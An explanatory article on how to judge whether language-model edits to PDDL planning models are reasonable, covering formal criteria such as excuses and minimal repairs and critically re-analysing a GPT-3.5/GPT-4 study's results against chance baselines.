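# Judging whether a language model's edits are reasonable when there is no single correct answer

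## What a model edit is and why judging one is hard

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner takes a formal description of a task and searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. Sometimes no plan exists, either because the description contains a mistake or because it is accurate but the goal can't be reached from the current situation. Something then has to change before the planner can succeed, and usually many changes would work. The planner can confirm that a changed task has a plan, but not that the change was sensible. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models, the text-generating programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, could pick out the changes likely to happen in real life.

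### A robot outside a locked kitchen

*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a household robot in the living room that is told to tidy the kitchen table. The kitchen door is locked, so the robot cannot find a plan.

A *planning model* of this situation has three parts: the facts that hold at the start, the actions available to the robot, and the goal. Each action has conditions that must hold before the robot can take it and effects that hold afterwards. Researchers usually write planning models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from 1998 and is readable by most planners. PDDL divides a description into two files (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025, *LLMs as Planning Modelers*). The domain file holds what similar tasks have in common, especially the actions. The problem file holds the objects, starting facts and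 goal of one task. For a delivery truck, the domain file would define loading and unloading, and the problem file would list the packages and their destinations.

A pared-down version of the kitchen task, without the lines that declare types and objects, might run as follows:

```
(:action go
  :parameters (?from ?to - room ?d - door)
  :precondition (and (at ?from)
                     (connects ?from ?to ?d)
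                     (unlocked ?d))
  :effect (and (at ?to) (not (at ?from))))

(:action tidy-up
  :parameters (?r - room)
  :precondition (at ?r)
  :effect (tidy ?r))

(:init (at living-room)
       (connects living-room kitchen door1))

(:goal (tidy kitchen))
```

Words that begin with a question mark are placeholders. The robot can go from one room to another if it is in the first room, a door connects the two, and that door is unlocked. It can tidy whatever room it is in. Planners treat any fact missing from the starting list as false, and `(unlocked door1)` is missing, so the door is locked. The robot can therefore only tidy the living room, which serves no purpose.

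### Two tasks, and too many answers

A *model edit* is a change to a planning model, such as adding `(unlocked door1)` to the starting facts. Göbelbecker and colleagues note that an edit can also change the goal or the actions, and that it sometimes makes sense to add a new object, such as a spare key. They concentrate on the starting state, partly because there are far more possible changes to actions. Caglar and colleagues also keep to the starting facts. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) instead study edits that add or remove the conditions and effects of actions.

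Caglar and colleagues tested language models on two tasks. In *unsolvability*, no plan works in the planning model, and the edit must make one possible. In *executability*, a supplied plan does not work in the planning model, and the edit must make that particular plan work.

With two rooms and one door, the description allows nine possible facts, of which two hold at the start. The other seven can be added to the starting state in 127 combinations. The problem becomes solvable with 112 of these, which are the ones that include at least one of three facts: that the door is unlocked, that the robot is in the kitchen, or that the kitchen is already tidy. If the robot's owner insists that the plan be to go through the door and then tidy the kitchen, only the 64 combinations that unlock the door still pass. Requiring this plan ensures that the edit includes the sensible fact, but still allows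 needless ones, such as a door that leads from the kitchen back into the kitchen.

Published examples are similar. Göbelbecker and colleagues describe a robot that must reach a room behind a locked door, but the key is in another locked room. One could unlock the door, put the key in the robot's hand, move the key into the room where the robot stands, invent a new key, or declare that the robot has already arrived. They remark that there are usually several possible changes.

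A sample prompt from Caglar and colleagues describes a traveller who must get from one city to another by bus or taxi. It lists twenty edits for a language model to choose from. Each edit adds a single fact and makes the trip possible. In this domain, an edit is reasonable only if it starts a bus or taxi service between neighbouring cities. Two of the twenty qualify: one starts a bus service and the other a taxi service along the same missing link. Sixteen start services between cities that are not neighbours, and the remaining two place the traveller in a second city without removing them from the first. A random choice would be reasonable one time in ten.

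Their companion example for executability gives a three-leg journey for which one bus service is missing. All twenty options add that bus, but nineteen also add a second fact that the journey never uses, in one case a bus from a city to itself.

A search algorithm has no basis for preferring one of these edits to another. It generates candidate changes and runs a *checker* on each, a program that tests whether the edited task meets the formal requirement, such as having a plan. Caglar and colleagues say that the edits that pass are logically equivalent, so the search treats them as equally likely. People do not treat them that way, and Caglar and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which users responded differently to logically equivalent explanations.

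Preferring the smallest edit removes the padding, but several edits can tie for smallest. Unlocking the kitchen door and declaring the kitchen tidy each take one added fact, as do all twenty options in the traveller's first list. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher describe a repair program, built on logic and search, that selects repairs by size alone and returns an arbitrary one when there is a tie. They add that the true repair may not be among the smallest, and that the program can then miss it altogether.

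The program also makes no use of the names in the file. If `kitchen`, `unlocked` and every other name were replaced with arbitrary codes, a planner would find exactly the same plans. But whether an edit is sensible depends on what the names mean to somebody who knows about doors and kitchens. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about such things, so there is reason to hope they can help.

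### Sound and reasonable

Caglar and colleagues call an edited planning model *sound* if it meets the task's formal requirement, which is either that the problem now has a plan or that the supplied plan now works. An edit is *reasonable* if it is likely or sensible in the real world by some stated criterion. An edit can have both properties, one or neither. In the robot example, an edit counts as reasonable if somebody at home could easily make the change and the robot would still have to do the tidying.

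| | Reasonable | Unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Unlock the kitchen door. | Declare the kitchen already tidy, or delete the condition that a door must be unlocked, so that the robot passes through locked ones. |
| **Unsound** | Leave the kitchen key beside the robot. The description contains no action for using a key, so there is still no plan. | Declare that the locked door leads from the kitchen back into the kitchen. |

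The case of the key is the easiest to overlook. A person would think the key a good idea, and it would work in a fuller planning model that included an action for unlocking doors. It fails here because this model has no such action, so whether an edit is sound depends on the model's description of the world as much as on the world itself.

Reasonableness is harder to define, even in so small an example. The criterion was clear enough until we considered carrying the robot into the kitchen, which nobody had in mind when writing it. The criterion allows this edit, because somebody with a key could do it in a minute and the tidying would still need to be done. But plenty of people would find it odd to carry a robot through a door instead of leaving the door open for it.

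Whether an edit is reasonable also depends on its purpose, so an evaluator has to state that purpose. Caglar and colleagues distinguish edits that correct a wrong description from edits that propose a change to a world that is already described correctly. Göbelbecker and colleagues had encountered wrong descriptions with a real household robot, whose vision system sometimes failed to detect an object on a table that the planner needed. If a robot's information about the kitchen is out of date, the edit "the kitchen is already tidy" may be a true correction. But if the edit is meant to propose a change to the world, the same line of PDDL removes the task without doing it. Caglar and colleagues wrote their prompts for changes to the world.

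### Grading against a list

No program can test reasonableness directly, so evaluators write down beforehand what they will accept. An *acceptable set* is the list or rule that defines which changes count as reasonable, like the rule about neighbouring cities. A *reference* is a single known answer that evaluators compare outputs with. They often get one by deliberately damaging a correct planning model and keeping the original as the reference.

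In the traveller's case, suppose an evaluator had made the trip impossible by deleting a bus service between two neighbouring cities. A language model that proposes a taxi on the same route satisfies the rule but does not match the reference. Marking the taxi wrong would be a *false rejection*, a valid answer counted as an error. *Coverage* is the share of a system's valid answers that the acceptable set or reference contains. If a system gives twenty valid answers and the set or reference contains fifteen of them, coverage is 75 per cent and the other five are false rejections.

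The opposite mistake is a *false acceptance*, in which an invalid or unreasonable answer passes. Loose rules make this more likely. One of the nineteen padded edits for the three-leg journey adds the missing bus and also a taxi between two neighbouring cities that already have a bus. Both services connect neighbouring cities, so the edit satisfies the rule, but the taxi is unnecessary. Accepting this edit is a false acceptance only if needless changes matter, which the rule doesn't specify.

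Tightening a list to keep out bad answers tends to exclude good ones too. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe the same tension in automatic software repair, where a *patch* is a change to a program's code and a suite of tests checks whether it works. Weak tests let faulty patches through, and tests written around the developer's own solution can reward patches just for resembling it. The paper cites a study in which 45 of the 177 patches that reviewers considered correct differed in their code from the developer's version, so a grader who required an exact match would have rejected about a quarter of them.

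### Words with more than one meaning

"Model editing" also has another, probably more common sense, which is editing the language model itself. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes the aim as changing what a language model knows by making targeted edits to its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. An editor might, for instance, alter the stored association between Rome and Italy. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, use the term in this sense. For them, a good edit makes the language model give the new answer, leaves its unrelated knowledge intact, and lets it apply the new fact to harder questions. Tantakoun and colleagues instead use "Model Editing" as their heading for the repair of planning models, in which the language model proposes a few lines of PDDL and its own weights don't change.

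"Plausible" is easier to misread, because in ordinary English it is close to "reasonable". In program repair it is a technical term for a patch that passes its tests, which makes it closer to "sound". *BRIEF* (2026), which presents a method for guiding language models that repair code, counts a patch as plausible if the project compiles and passes all the developers' tests, and as correct only if it implements the intended behaviour. In one of its configurations, only 256 of the 336 plausible patches were correct. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher instead call a repair "semantically plausible" if it fits the meanings of the names in the file, whether or not it passes any test.

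A model edit can be hard to judge because several answers may be right while the evaluator has written down only one or a few. Text correction, question answering and code repair pose the same problem, so evidence from them is useful here. For example, a learner of English may write "at the beach" or "on the beach", and *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) points out that scoring against a reference marks such legitimate variants as errors.

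## Formal definitions of a reasonable change

Some edits are bad for reasons a program can detect. For example, an edit might declare the kitchen tidy, which achieves the goal without any tidying, or add a door from the kitchen back into the kitchen, which is of no use in any plan. Planning researchers have written definitions that exclude edits like these using only the planning model.

### Four grades of excuse

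Göbelbecker and colleagues use the word *excuse* for a change to the starting state that would have let a robot find a plan. They define plain, acceptable, good and perfect excuses, each stricter than the one before. In their example, a robot stands in room 0, which has locked doors to room 1 and room 2. The key to room 1 is in room 2, and the key to room 2 is in room 1. The robot's goal is to be in room 1.

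A plain excuse may add objects but not remove them, and it must make the task solvable without changing any variable that contributes to the goal. A variable contributes to the goal if, in some state where the goal is false, giving it a new value would make the goal true. Here the robot's position contributes to the goal, so no excuse may move the robot.

The meaning of "anywhere else" depends on how the file records positions. Göbelbecker and colleagues use one variable that holds one room at a time. Many PDDL files instead have a separate true-or-false fact for each place. In those files, only the fact "the robot is in room 1" contributes to the goal. Göbelbecker and colleagues avoid that format because changing a single fact often leaves an object in two places at once, or in none.

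An *acceptable* excuse contains no needless changes. Moving both keys into room 0 is not acceptable, because either key would be enough. The robot can open door 1 directly with key 1, or use key 2 to fetch key 1 from room 2 first. This test compares an excuse only with subsets of its own changes, so it is weaker than requiring the fewest changes. Adding a new key takes three changes, because the key has to exist, be within reach and fit door 1, while moving an existing key takes one. Both excuses are acceptable, because the new key helps only if all three changes are made.

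The third grade concerns whether one excuse explains another. A plan that works once the first excuse is granted needs certain facts to hold at the start. If a second excuse would let the robot achieve those facts from the original starting state, the second is at least as good as the first. For example, the first excuse might be that door 1 is unlocked. The plan is to walk through the door, which requires the robot to be in room 0 and the door to be unlocked. If key 1 had been in room 0, the robot could have unlocked the door itself. Göbelbecker and colleagues therefore call the unlocked door an unsatisfactory excuse, explained by the position of the key.

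A *good* excuse is one that no better excuse explains. Tracing excuses back usually ends at facts that no action can change, such as which door a key fits, but it can also lead in a circle. If the robot held key 2, it could unlock door 2, and if door 2 were unlocked, it could fetch key 1, open door 1 and pick up key 2. Göbelbecker and colleagues compare this to the song "There's a Hole in the Bucket". They count excuses in such a circle as good because these seem at least as intuitive as inventing a new key or door.

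This grade measures how deep an explanation goes, which is useful to someone looking for a fault in a description, but it doesn't predict well what people would do. For example, a caretaker with a master key would unlock door 1.

A *perfect* excuse is a good excuse with the lowest cost. Each fact has a cost, and an excuse's cost is the sum of the costs of the facts it changes. The definition requires only that adding changes to an excuse never lowers its cost. Göbelbecker and colleagues say that the costs are "just an estimate", because the planner has no action that would turn the real starting state into the excused one. In their experiments, filling in a missing value cost half as much as changing an existing one, which they thought natural. Their program also assigns the same cost to all facts of one kind, so unlocking a garden gate would cost as much as unlocking a bank vault.

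To find excuses, they give an ordinary planner extra actions that rewrite the starting facts. The planner may use these only before its first real action, and their costs are set so high that it never makes a worse edit just to shorten the plan. The lowest-cost plan then always yields an acceptable excuse, which is perfect if it changes only facts that no real action could change. In tests on rings of locked rooms, an exact search found excuses of cost 1 within a 30-minute limit, but only for rings of up to 12 rooms. A faster search returned excuses of cost 2 for rings of six or more rooms.

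### The smallest repair

Excuses don't change the actions, so they often can't help when the mistake is in an action. *A Planning Approach to Repair Domains with Incomplete Action Effects* (Gragera, Fuentetaja and colleagues, 2023) describes a bartending task whose author forgot to write that washing a glass makes it clean. Marking the glass as clean at the start doesn't solve the problem if the glass gets dirty again.

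Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023), in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, repair a planning model's actions using a plan that the modeller knows is valid but the model rejects. The plan serves as a test case, as in software testing. A repair may remove a condition from an action, or add or remove an effect, and the solution is the smallest set of repairs that makes the plan work. Lin and colleagues require the fewest changes because otherwise one could always delete every condition of every action in the plan and add the goal to the effects of the last action. This would repair any planning model without helping the modeller find the real mistake.

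Their program runs the plan until it reaches an action whose conditions don't hold. It then lists every repair that could help with one missing fact. The action could drop the condition, an earlier action could supply the fact, or an earlier action could stop deleting it. Any solution must include at least one repair from this list. The program finds the smallest set of repairs that includes at least one from every list so far, applies it, and runs the plan again, repeating until the plan works.

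A four-step plan in the paper fails because no action produces one of the facts it needs and the third step deletes another too early. Removing three conditions would fix the plan, but so would making two changes to a single action, which ranks higher under the criterion because it takes fewer changes. That repair ties with another, which makes one of those two changes and removes one condition from the last step.

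Even a unique smallest repair can be absurd. Suppose the robot is outside the locked kitchen and the supplied plan is to go through the door and then tidy. The first action fails because the door is locked, and no earlier action could have unlocked it. The only repair on the list is therefore to delete the condition that doors must be unlocked. This makes the plan work, but it also allows the robot to walk through any other locked door in the house. The repair would be right if the starting facts were correct and the plan really worked, because the planning model would then have to be wrong about doors. In the kitchen example these premises are false, and counting changes can't reveal that.

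Lin and colleagues leave it to the modeller to rule out implausible repairs and run the program again. They also planted errors and checked how often the program undid them. It did so in 72.63 per cent of the repairs it returned when each task supplied one plan, and in 76.43 per cent when several tasks shared a planning model. They do not treat these figures as a measure of quality. A modeller who has made an accidental mistake doesn't know what it is, and so can prefer one repair to another but cannot show that it is correct.

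Researchers still use this criterion. In *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans*, Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot (2026) remark that repairs are clearly not all equally desirable, and then minimise the number of repairs.

### The most likely new model

Caglar and colleagues replace size with probability. Write *M* for the existing planning model, *M′* for an edited one, and *U* for the use case, meaning the purpose of the edit. The quantity they want is the probability of the edited model given the other two, and the best edit is the one that makes this as high as possible among the sound models:

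$$M^{*} = \underset{M' \text{ sound}}{\arg\max}\; P(M' \mid M, U)$$

A planner can determine which models are sound. Caglar and colleagues use a language model to estimate the probability. They say the language model would need information about how probable different states of the world are, how likely someone is to take a particular action in a given situation, and how that action would change the world and its description. They add that a language model might have all this information and still combine it wrongly.

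Counting changes turns out to be a special case of this definition. Suppose that each possible change *i* happens independently of the others, with probability *pᵢ*. The probability that exactly the changes in a set *S* happen, relative to the probability that nothing changes, is

$$\prod_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If every *pᵢ* is the same and below one half, each further change multiplies an edit's probability by the same factor, which is less than one. The smallest sound edit is then the most likely, and edits of equal size tie. If the probabilities differ, each change can be given a weight of −log(*pᵢ*/(1−*pᵢ*)), and the sound edit with the lowest total weight is the most likely. Counting changes or adding up weights can therefore be read as a rather crude probability estimate.

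The assumption that changes are independent is the weakest part of the definition. A company that starts running buses from one town to another will normally run them back again. In the travel domain of Caglar and colleagues, each direction is a separate fact, so the natural edit adds two facts. If the traveller needs only the outward journey, the return service is a needless change. The two-fact excuse is therefore not acceptable, and ranking by number of changes would place it second, behind the excuse that adds only the outward service.

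### Correcting a description or changing the world

In the formula, the use case *U* is the purpose of the edit. The purpose can be to correct a wrong description, which Caglar and colleagues call *model misspecification*, or to change the world, which they call *updating the environment*. The two purposes give different probabilities.

For a correction, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(M' \mid M) \propto P(M') \times P(M \mid M')$$

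The first factor is the probability that *M′* is true of the world. The second is the probability that somebody would have written *M* if *M′* were true. A correction is therefore likely if *M′* describes an ordinary situation and *M* is an ordinary mistake to make in that situation. A change to the world involves no mistake, so its probability depends on who could make the change, what effort and resources they would need, and whether they would want to make it.

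Suppose a traveller appears to be stuck in one city. There is a 1 per cent chance that the tracking system is out of date and the traveller has already reached a second city, from which a taxi runs to the destination. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that the timetable omits a direct bus. As a correction to the records, moving the traveller to the second city is ten times as likely to be right as adding the bus. If the tracker and the timetable are both known to be right, moving the traveller no longer corrects anything, and as a proposal it assumes a journey the traveller has no way to make. Adding the bus is then the better edit, provided someone can be persuaded to run it.

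Caglar and colleagues observe that a change to the world can also be viewed as an action missing from the planning model. If the model included an action for opening a bus route, with a realistic cost, an ordinary planner could determine whether to use it, and no theory of edits would be needed. Göbelbecker and colleagues called their costs an estimate because the model lacks such actions.

### Twenty ways to reach city C

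One of Caglar and colleagues' sample prompts is small enough to work through by hand. It is the traveller's task from the previous section, with fourteen cities, a start in city A and a goal of city C. Buses run from A to B, from A to D and from D to J, and nothing runs onward from B or J, so the traveller can reach only B, D and J. Taxis run from F to S and from S to C, but no service runs to F. Five other services connect with neither these buses nor these taxis.

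A new service helps if it starts in A, B, D or J and ends in C, S or F. The prompt offers eighteen of these:

| From | To C | To S | To F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | bus, taxi | bus, taxi | bus |
| **B** | bus, taxi | taxi | bus |
| **D** | bus, taxi | bus, taxi | bus |
| **J** | none offered | bus, taxi | bus, taxi |

The other two options place the traveller in S or in F, and the existing taxis complete the journey from there. All twenty options are sound, but the list isn't complete, because six more services would work, as would placing the traveller directly in C.

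Göbelbecker's first rule removes the two options that move the traveller if the file stores the traveller's position as one variable. The file that Caglar and colleagues print has a separate fact for each city, so on a literal reading only "the traveller is in C" contributes to the goal, and both options pass the first rule. The third grade then rules them out. If the excuse is that the traveller is in S, a new bus from A to S explains it, because the traveller could then have reached S unaided. A new bus from A to F likewise explains the traveller being in F. The same eighteen services remain on both readings.

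None of the later steps gets any further:

| Requirement | Options left |
|---|---:|
| The edited task has a plan | 20 |
| The edit doesn't move the traveller | 18 |
| No part of the edit would be enough by itself | 18 |
| No other edit explains it | 18 |
| It changes the fewest facts | 18 |
| The new service joins neighbouring cities | 2 |

Each of the eighteen edits adds one fact, so all are the same size and none has a smaller part that would work. No action in the domain can create a bus or taxi service, so no other edit can explain one. Weights like those in Göbelbecker's program could rank the ten bus edits differently from the eight taxi edits, but they could not favour one route over another.

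The last row gives the rule about neighbouring cities that Caglar and colleagues wrote for this domain. B and C are the only pair of neighbours in the first table, so the remaining changes are a bus from B to C and a taxi from B to C. Caglar and colleagues assume that all the reasonable changes in a domain are equally likely, so the bus and the taxi tie. None of the six services missing from the prompt joins neighbours either, so a complete list would have left the same two changes.

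### Where the ranking comes from

Twelve lines of the planning model's problem file record which cities are neighbours, but neither travel action uses them in its conditions, so deleting them would not change the plans a planner finds. A careful reader might still guess that services run only between neighbours, because all ten existing services do and a service from A straight to C would be the first exception. But that guess generalises from ten cases, and soundness and minimality give no reason to make it. The rule is also not obviously true of the world, where express coaches pass through towns without stopping.

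Anyone who accepts the rule can easily build it into Göbelbecker's definition, which allows a separate penalty for every fact. With a penalty of 1 for a service between neighbouring cities and 10 for any other, the bus and the taxi from B to C would be the only perfect excuses. The definition would work equally well with the penalties reversed, and it would then select sixteen services that skip the neighbouring cities.

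Published penalties and rules differ in how they treat obstacles. Gragera and colleagues penalize a repair more heavily if it makes an action delete a fact, because they argue that when something blocks a path, it is better to look for another path than to delete the obstacle. In a cleaning-robot domain that Caglar and colleagues designed, the reasonable change is to move a chair or table out of the way. These approaches don't strictly contradict each other, since Gragera and colleagues repair actions while Caglar and colleagues edit starting facts. But in each case, a person had to think about obstacles specifically to decide how to treat them.

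*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) makes this dependence explicit. It defines a counterfactual scenario as a planning problem that one can reach from the original by a minimal sequence of allowed changes. The user has to supply the relation that determines which changes are allowed.

A language model can also determine which edits count as most reasonable. In one of their methods, Caglar and colleagues ask a language model to rank twenty candidate facts from most to least reasonable, then turn the ranking into penalties for a search program that looks for the edit with the lowest total. Each fact's penalty is larger than those of all the facts ranked above it combined, as with penalties of 1, 2, 4 and 8. An edit that uses the top three facts has a total penalty of 7, so it beats an edit that uses only the fourth, which has a penalty of 8. The method thus puts the language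 model's ranking ahead of the usual preference for small edits. The search still guarantees that any edit it returns is sound, but if the ranking is unreasonable, the edit with the lowest penalty will be too.

The rule against changing the goal also rests on a judgement. Göbelbecker and colleagues adopted it in 2010 because ignoring a goal would not usually count as an excuse. But people often adjust their goals sensibly. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, give the example of a driver who meets a roadblock and parks further from the destination. They also describe a delivery truck that runs low on fuel and could either deliver only one of its two packages or leave both at a point along the way. They call the second option a reasonable compromise. The 2010 rule would exclude all of these edits, as well as edits that just ignore the goal.

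Pozanco and colleagues surveyed research on changing the actions, the starting state and the goal. They found that most methods offer no way to compare the benefits of different kinds of change, such as adding an action and modifying the goal. In the truck example, such a comparison would be between adding a road and letting a package arrive late.

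## Experiments with a list of acceptable changes fixed in advance

If a formal definition alone can't identify the sensible edit, someone has to specify which edits are acceptable. Caglar and colleagues did this when they designed their test problems, then counted how often two language models proposed an acceptable edit. An early version of the work, *Towards More Likely Models for AI Planning* by Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues, appeared at a machine-learning workshop in 2023, and the full paper followed in March 2024. Caglar and colleagues call it the first work to use language models to edit planning models.

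The language models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Both are long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The design is still worth studying, because anyone who grades edits against a list has to make the same choices.

### Four rules for five domains

| Domain | Task | Changes that count as reasonable | Problems |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Travel | Get from one city to another by bus or taxi. | Starting a bus or taxi service between neighbouring cities | 245 |
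| Roomba | Clean a room. Walls, chairs and tables may block the way there. | Removing a chair or table and marking the path as clear | 100 |
| Barman-simple | Prepare drinks, using only clean containers. | Marking containers as clean | 61 |
| Logistics-simple | Move a package between stations, using only trucks marked as ready. | Marking trucks as ready | 89 |
| Logistics | The public planning domain that Logistics-simple simplifies. | None stated | 69 |

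Caglar and colleagues made each problem by taking one that had a plan and deleting one to four starting facts of the reasonable kind, so that no plan remained. For the executability task, they supplied a plan that had worked before the deletion. Restoring the deleted facts solves either task, so every problem has at least one answer that is both sound and reasonable.

The rules are less strict about edits that do too much. In Barman-simple, the deleted facts all have the form "this container is clean". An edit that marks every container in the bar as clean must restore whichever facts were missing, and it makes no other kind of change. This edit is sound and meets the rule for being reasonable, even if the drink needed only one glass. Marking every truck as ready has the same effect in Logistics-simple. Since Caglar and colleagues treat all reasonable changes as equally likely, they cannot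 rank the one-glass edit above the one that cleans the whole bar.

The Roomba rule has a different problem. It requires both removing the chair and marking the path as clear, but the printed prompts request only facts to add. The longer version of the paper lists this restriction among the study's limitations. A language model that followed such a prompt exactly could mark the path as clear but couldn't remove the chair. One sample answer removes the chairs anyway. The paper doesn't specify whether an answer that only marked the path as clear earned credit.

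### Three ways to use the language model

In the simplest method, the language model works alone. It receives the planning model (and, for executability, the plan) and proposes the most reasonable set of facts to add.

The other two methods combine the language model with a search program. In the *choosing* method, the search collects sound edits until it has expanded 5,000 nodes (10,000 for executability) or two hours have passed, and the language model then chooses one. The *ranking* method turns the language model's ranking of twenty missing facts into penalties for the search. The model ranks the facts without considering whether they would solve the problem. Caglar and colleagues ruled out a fourth method, consulting the language model during the search, as too expensive.

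A language model working alone can return an unsound edit, while the two combined methods return either a sound edit or nothing. Both choosing and ranking return nothing when the search runs out of time or steps. Ranking also returns nothing when the twenty facts don't include those needed for the problem.

One failed sample answer, for the traveller's trip from city A to city C, repeats all 23 starting facts, although the prompt asked only for new ones. It then adds that the traveller is also in city O and in city X. This puts the traveller in three cities at once, and the task is still unsolvable because no bus or taxi leaves O or X.

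The sample for the ranking method is worse. In this Barman-simple problem, the plan fails only because shot glass A is not marked as clean. The printed list of twenty facts includes clean glasses C and D, but not A. Nineteen of the facts mention objects that don't exist in the problem, and the other was already true, so no search could repair the plan with that list. Either the language model invented the objects or the appendix pairs its answer with the wrong problem.

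### Seven hypotheses

Caglar and colleagues set out seven hypotheses, which they number H1 to H7, and drew the same conclusions for unsolvability and executability.

| | Hypothesis | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Language models can find sound edits. | Supported |
| H2 | Language models can find reasonable edits. | Supported |
| H3 | A more capable language model finds more sound edits. | Supported |
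| H4 | A more capable language model finds more reasonable edits. | Supported |
| H5 | Both methods that include a search do significantly better than the language model alone. | Contradicted |
| H6 | Language models do better in public domains, which they have probably seen already. | Inconclusive |
| H7 | Language models do worse as the task becomes more complex. | Not observed |

H1 and H2 have no threshold, so almost any count above zero would support them. Caglar and colleagues describe "surprising proficiency", but whether a result is surprising depends on what one expected.

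For H7, they measured complexity by the number of missing facts and the length of the plan, and found that GPT-4's unsound answers were spread evenly across both measures. Their charts cover only soundness, so they don't show whether reasonable edits become harder to find in larger problems. The hardest cases may also be missing, because problems too long for the prompt were never given to the language model. H3 to H6 need a closer look at the numbers.

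### One count, two rates

These are the results for the language models working alone:

| Task and language model | Problems | Sound | Reasonable | Reasonable, as a share of sound edits | Reasonable, as a share of all problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsolvability, GPT-3.5 | 484 | 276 | 9 | 3% | 2% |
| Unsolvability, GPT-4 | 564 | 399 | 136 | 34% | 24% |
| Executability, GPT-3.5 | 484 | 174 | 53 | 30% | 11% |
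| Executability, GPT-4 | 563 | 493 | 264 | 54% | 47% |

Caglar and colleagues print reasonable edits as a fraction of sound ones. This is a *conditional* rate, because it leaves out every problem for which the method produced nothing sound. The *joint* rate, in the last column, counts those problems as failures. The two are related by

$$P(\text{sound and reasonable}) = P(\text{sound}) \times P(\text{reasonable} \mid \text{sound})$$

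For GPT-4 on unsolvability, that is 0.71 × 0.34 = 0.24.

The conditional rate helps someone decide whether to trust an edit that passed the planner, but it is a poor way to compare methods, because each method's rate is calculated only over its own sound edits. On the 245 executability problems in Travel, the ranking method with GPT-3.5 produced 31 sound edits, all of them reasonable, while GPT-4 alone produced 225, of which 130 were reasonable. GPT-3.5 therefore has the higher conditional rate, 100 per cent against 58 per cent, but it found a sound and reasonable edit for only 13 per cent of the problems, against 53 per cent for GPT-4. The 31 problems may also have been the easy ones, in which case we can infer little about the rest from the 100 per cent.

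Separating the two factors also affects the interpretation of H3 and H4. Caglar and colleagues write that the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 improved soundness most, which surprised them because they expected a language model to be better at sensing what is likely than at reasoning. The executability results fit their description: soundness rose from 36 to 88 per cent, and the reasonable share of sound edits from 30 to 54 per cent. On the unsolvability task, however, the larger gain was in what they had expected a language model to be better at: the reasonable share of sound edits rose from 3 to 34 per cent, while soundness rose only from 57 to 71 per cent.

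The two language models were not tested on the same problems, though. GPT-3.5 could accept 4,096 tokens (word fragments) and GPT-4 could accept 8,192, and Caglar and colleagues had to leave out any problem that didn't fit. The number of problems differed only in Roomba, where GPT-3.5 was tested on 20 and GPT-4 on 100, or 99 for executability. Roomba was also GPT-4's weakest domain for soundness, so the extra problems lowered its average. Without Roomba, both models were tested on the same number of problems, 464. On unsolvability, GPT-4 then found sound edits for 78 per cent and reasonable ones for 28 per cent, compared with 59 and 2 per cent for GPT-3.5.

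### What guessing would score

Caglar and colleagues don't report how well a random choice would have done. This would have been easy to calculate for the choosing method, because the search had already produced the options.

The printed unsolvability problem gives a rough estimate of chance performance for Travel, since two of its twenty options are reasonable. If that share were typical, random choices would be reasonable in about 24 or 25 of the 245 problems. GPT-3.5 chose a reasonable edit in 24, which would be indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-4 did so in 63, which would be about two and a half times the chance level.

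A language model working alone can go wrong in far more ways. In the printed problem, 579 possible facts are missing from the starting state. Adding any one of 27 of these would make the trip possible, but only two of the 27 are reasonable. A fact chosen at random would therefore be sound about 5 per cent of the time, and a sound fact chosen at random would be reasonable about 7 per cent of the time.

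GPT-3.5 alone found sound edits for 97 of the 245 Travel problems, or 40 per cent, which is far above 5 per cent. Seven of those 97 edits were reasonable, again 7 per cent. So GPT-3.5 had learned something about making the trip possible but showed no sign of preferring sensible routes. Of GPT-4's 164 sound edits, 66 were reasonable, or 40 per cent, which is hard to attribute to chance.

This comparison extrapolates from one problem and considers only edits of a single fact. Larger maps would give different percentages, so the match for GPT-3.5 may be partly coincidence. A proper baseline would calculate the share of reasonable options for each problem and average the results.

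The chance baseline for executability depends on how the rule is interpreted. In the printed three-leg journey, only one of the twenty options adds the missing bus and nothing else, so it is the only reasonable edit if needless additions are disallowed. If they are allowed, the answer depends on whether "neighbouring" works in both directions. The file lists each direction separately, so city J may be listed as a neighbour of city F without the reverse being listed. Three options pass if the extra service has to follow the recorded direction, and seven pass if it can run either way. A random choice would therefore be reasonable 5, 15 or 35 per cent of the time. With the choosing method, GPT-3.5 picked a reasonable edit in 38 of the 89 Travel problems for which the search found options, or 43 per cent, which is far above the lowest baseline but only modestly above the highest.

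### The domain without a rule

To test H6, Caglar and colleagues compared the public Logistics domain with their own simplified version. They expected GPT-4 to do better on the public one because it had probably seen it in training. On unsolvability, GPT-4 found sound edits slightly more often in the public domain (65 of 69 problems) than in the simplified one (77 of 89). But only one of the 65 was reasonable, compared with 28 of the 77. They concluded that the evidence on H6 was inconclusive and that language models are fickle.

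A simpler explanation is that the two scores measure different things. The paper gives a rule for each of the four domains it describes, but public Logistics is not among them. The rule for Logistics-simple can't be applied to public Logistics because Caglar and colleagues added the "ready" mark on trucks when they simplified the domain. Caglar's doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (2025), which includes the study, describes the same four domains and also gives no rule for public Logistics.

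GPT-4 succeeded once in 65 attempts. Caglar and colleagues write that they measured reasonableness against the "ground truth" created when they generated the problems. This most likely means that they checked each edit against the facts they had deleted, or similar facts.

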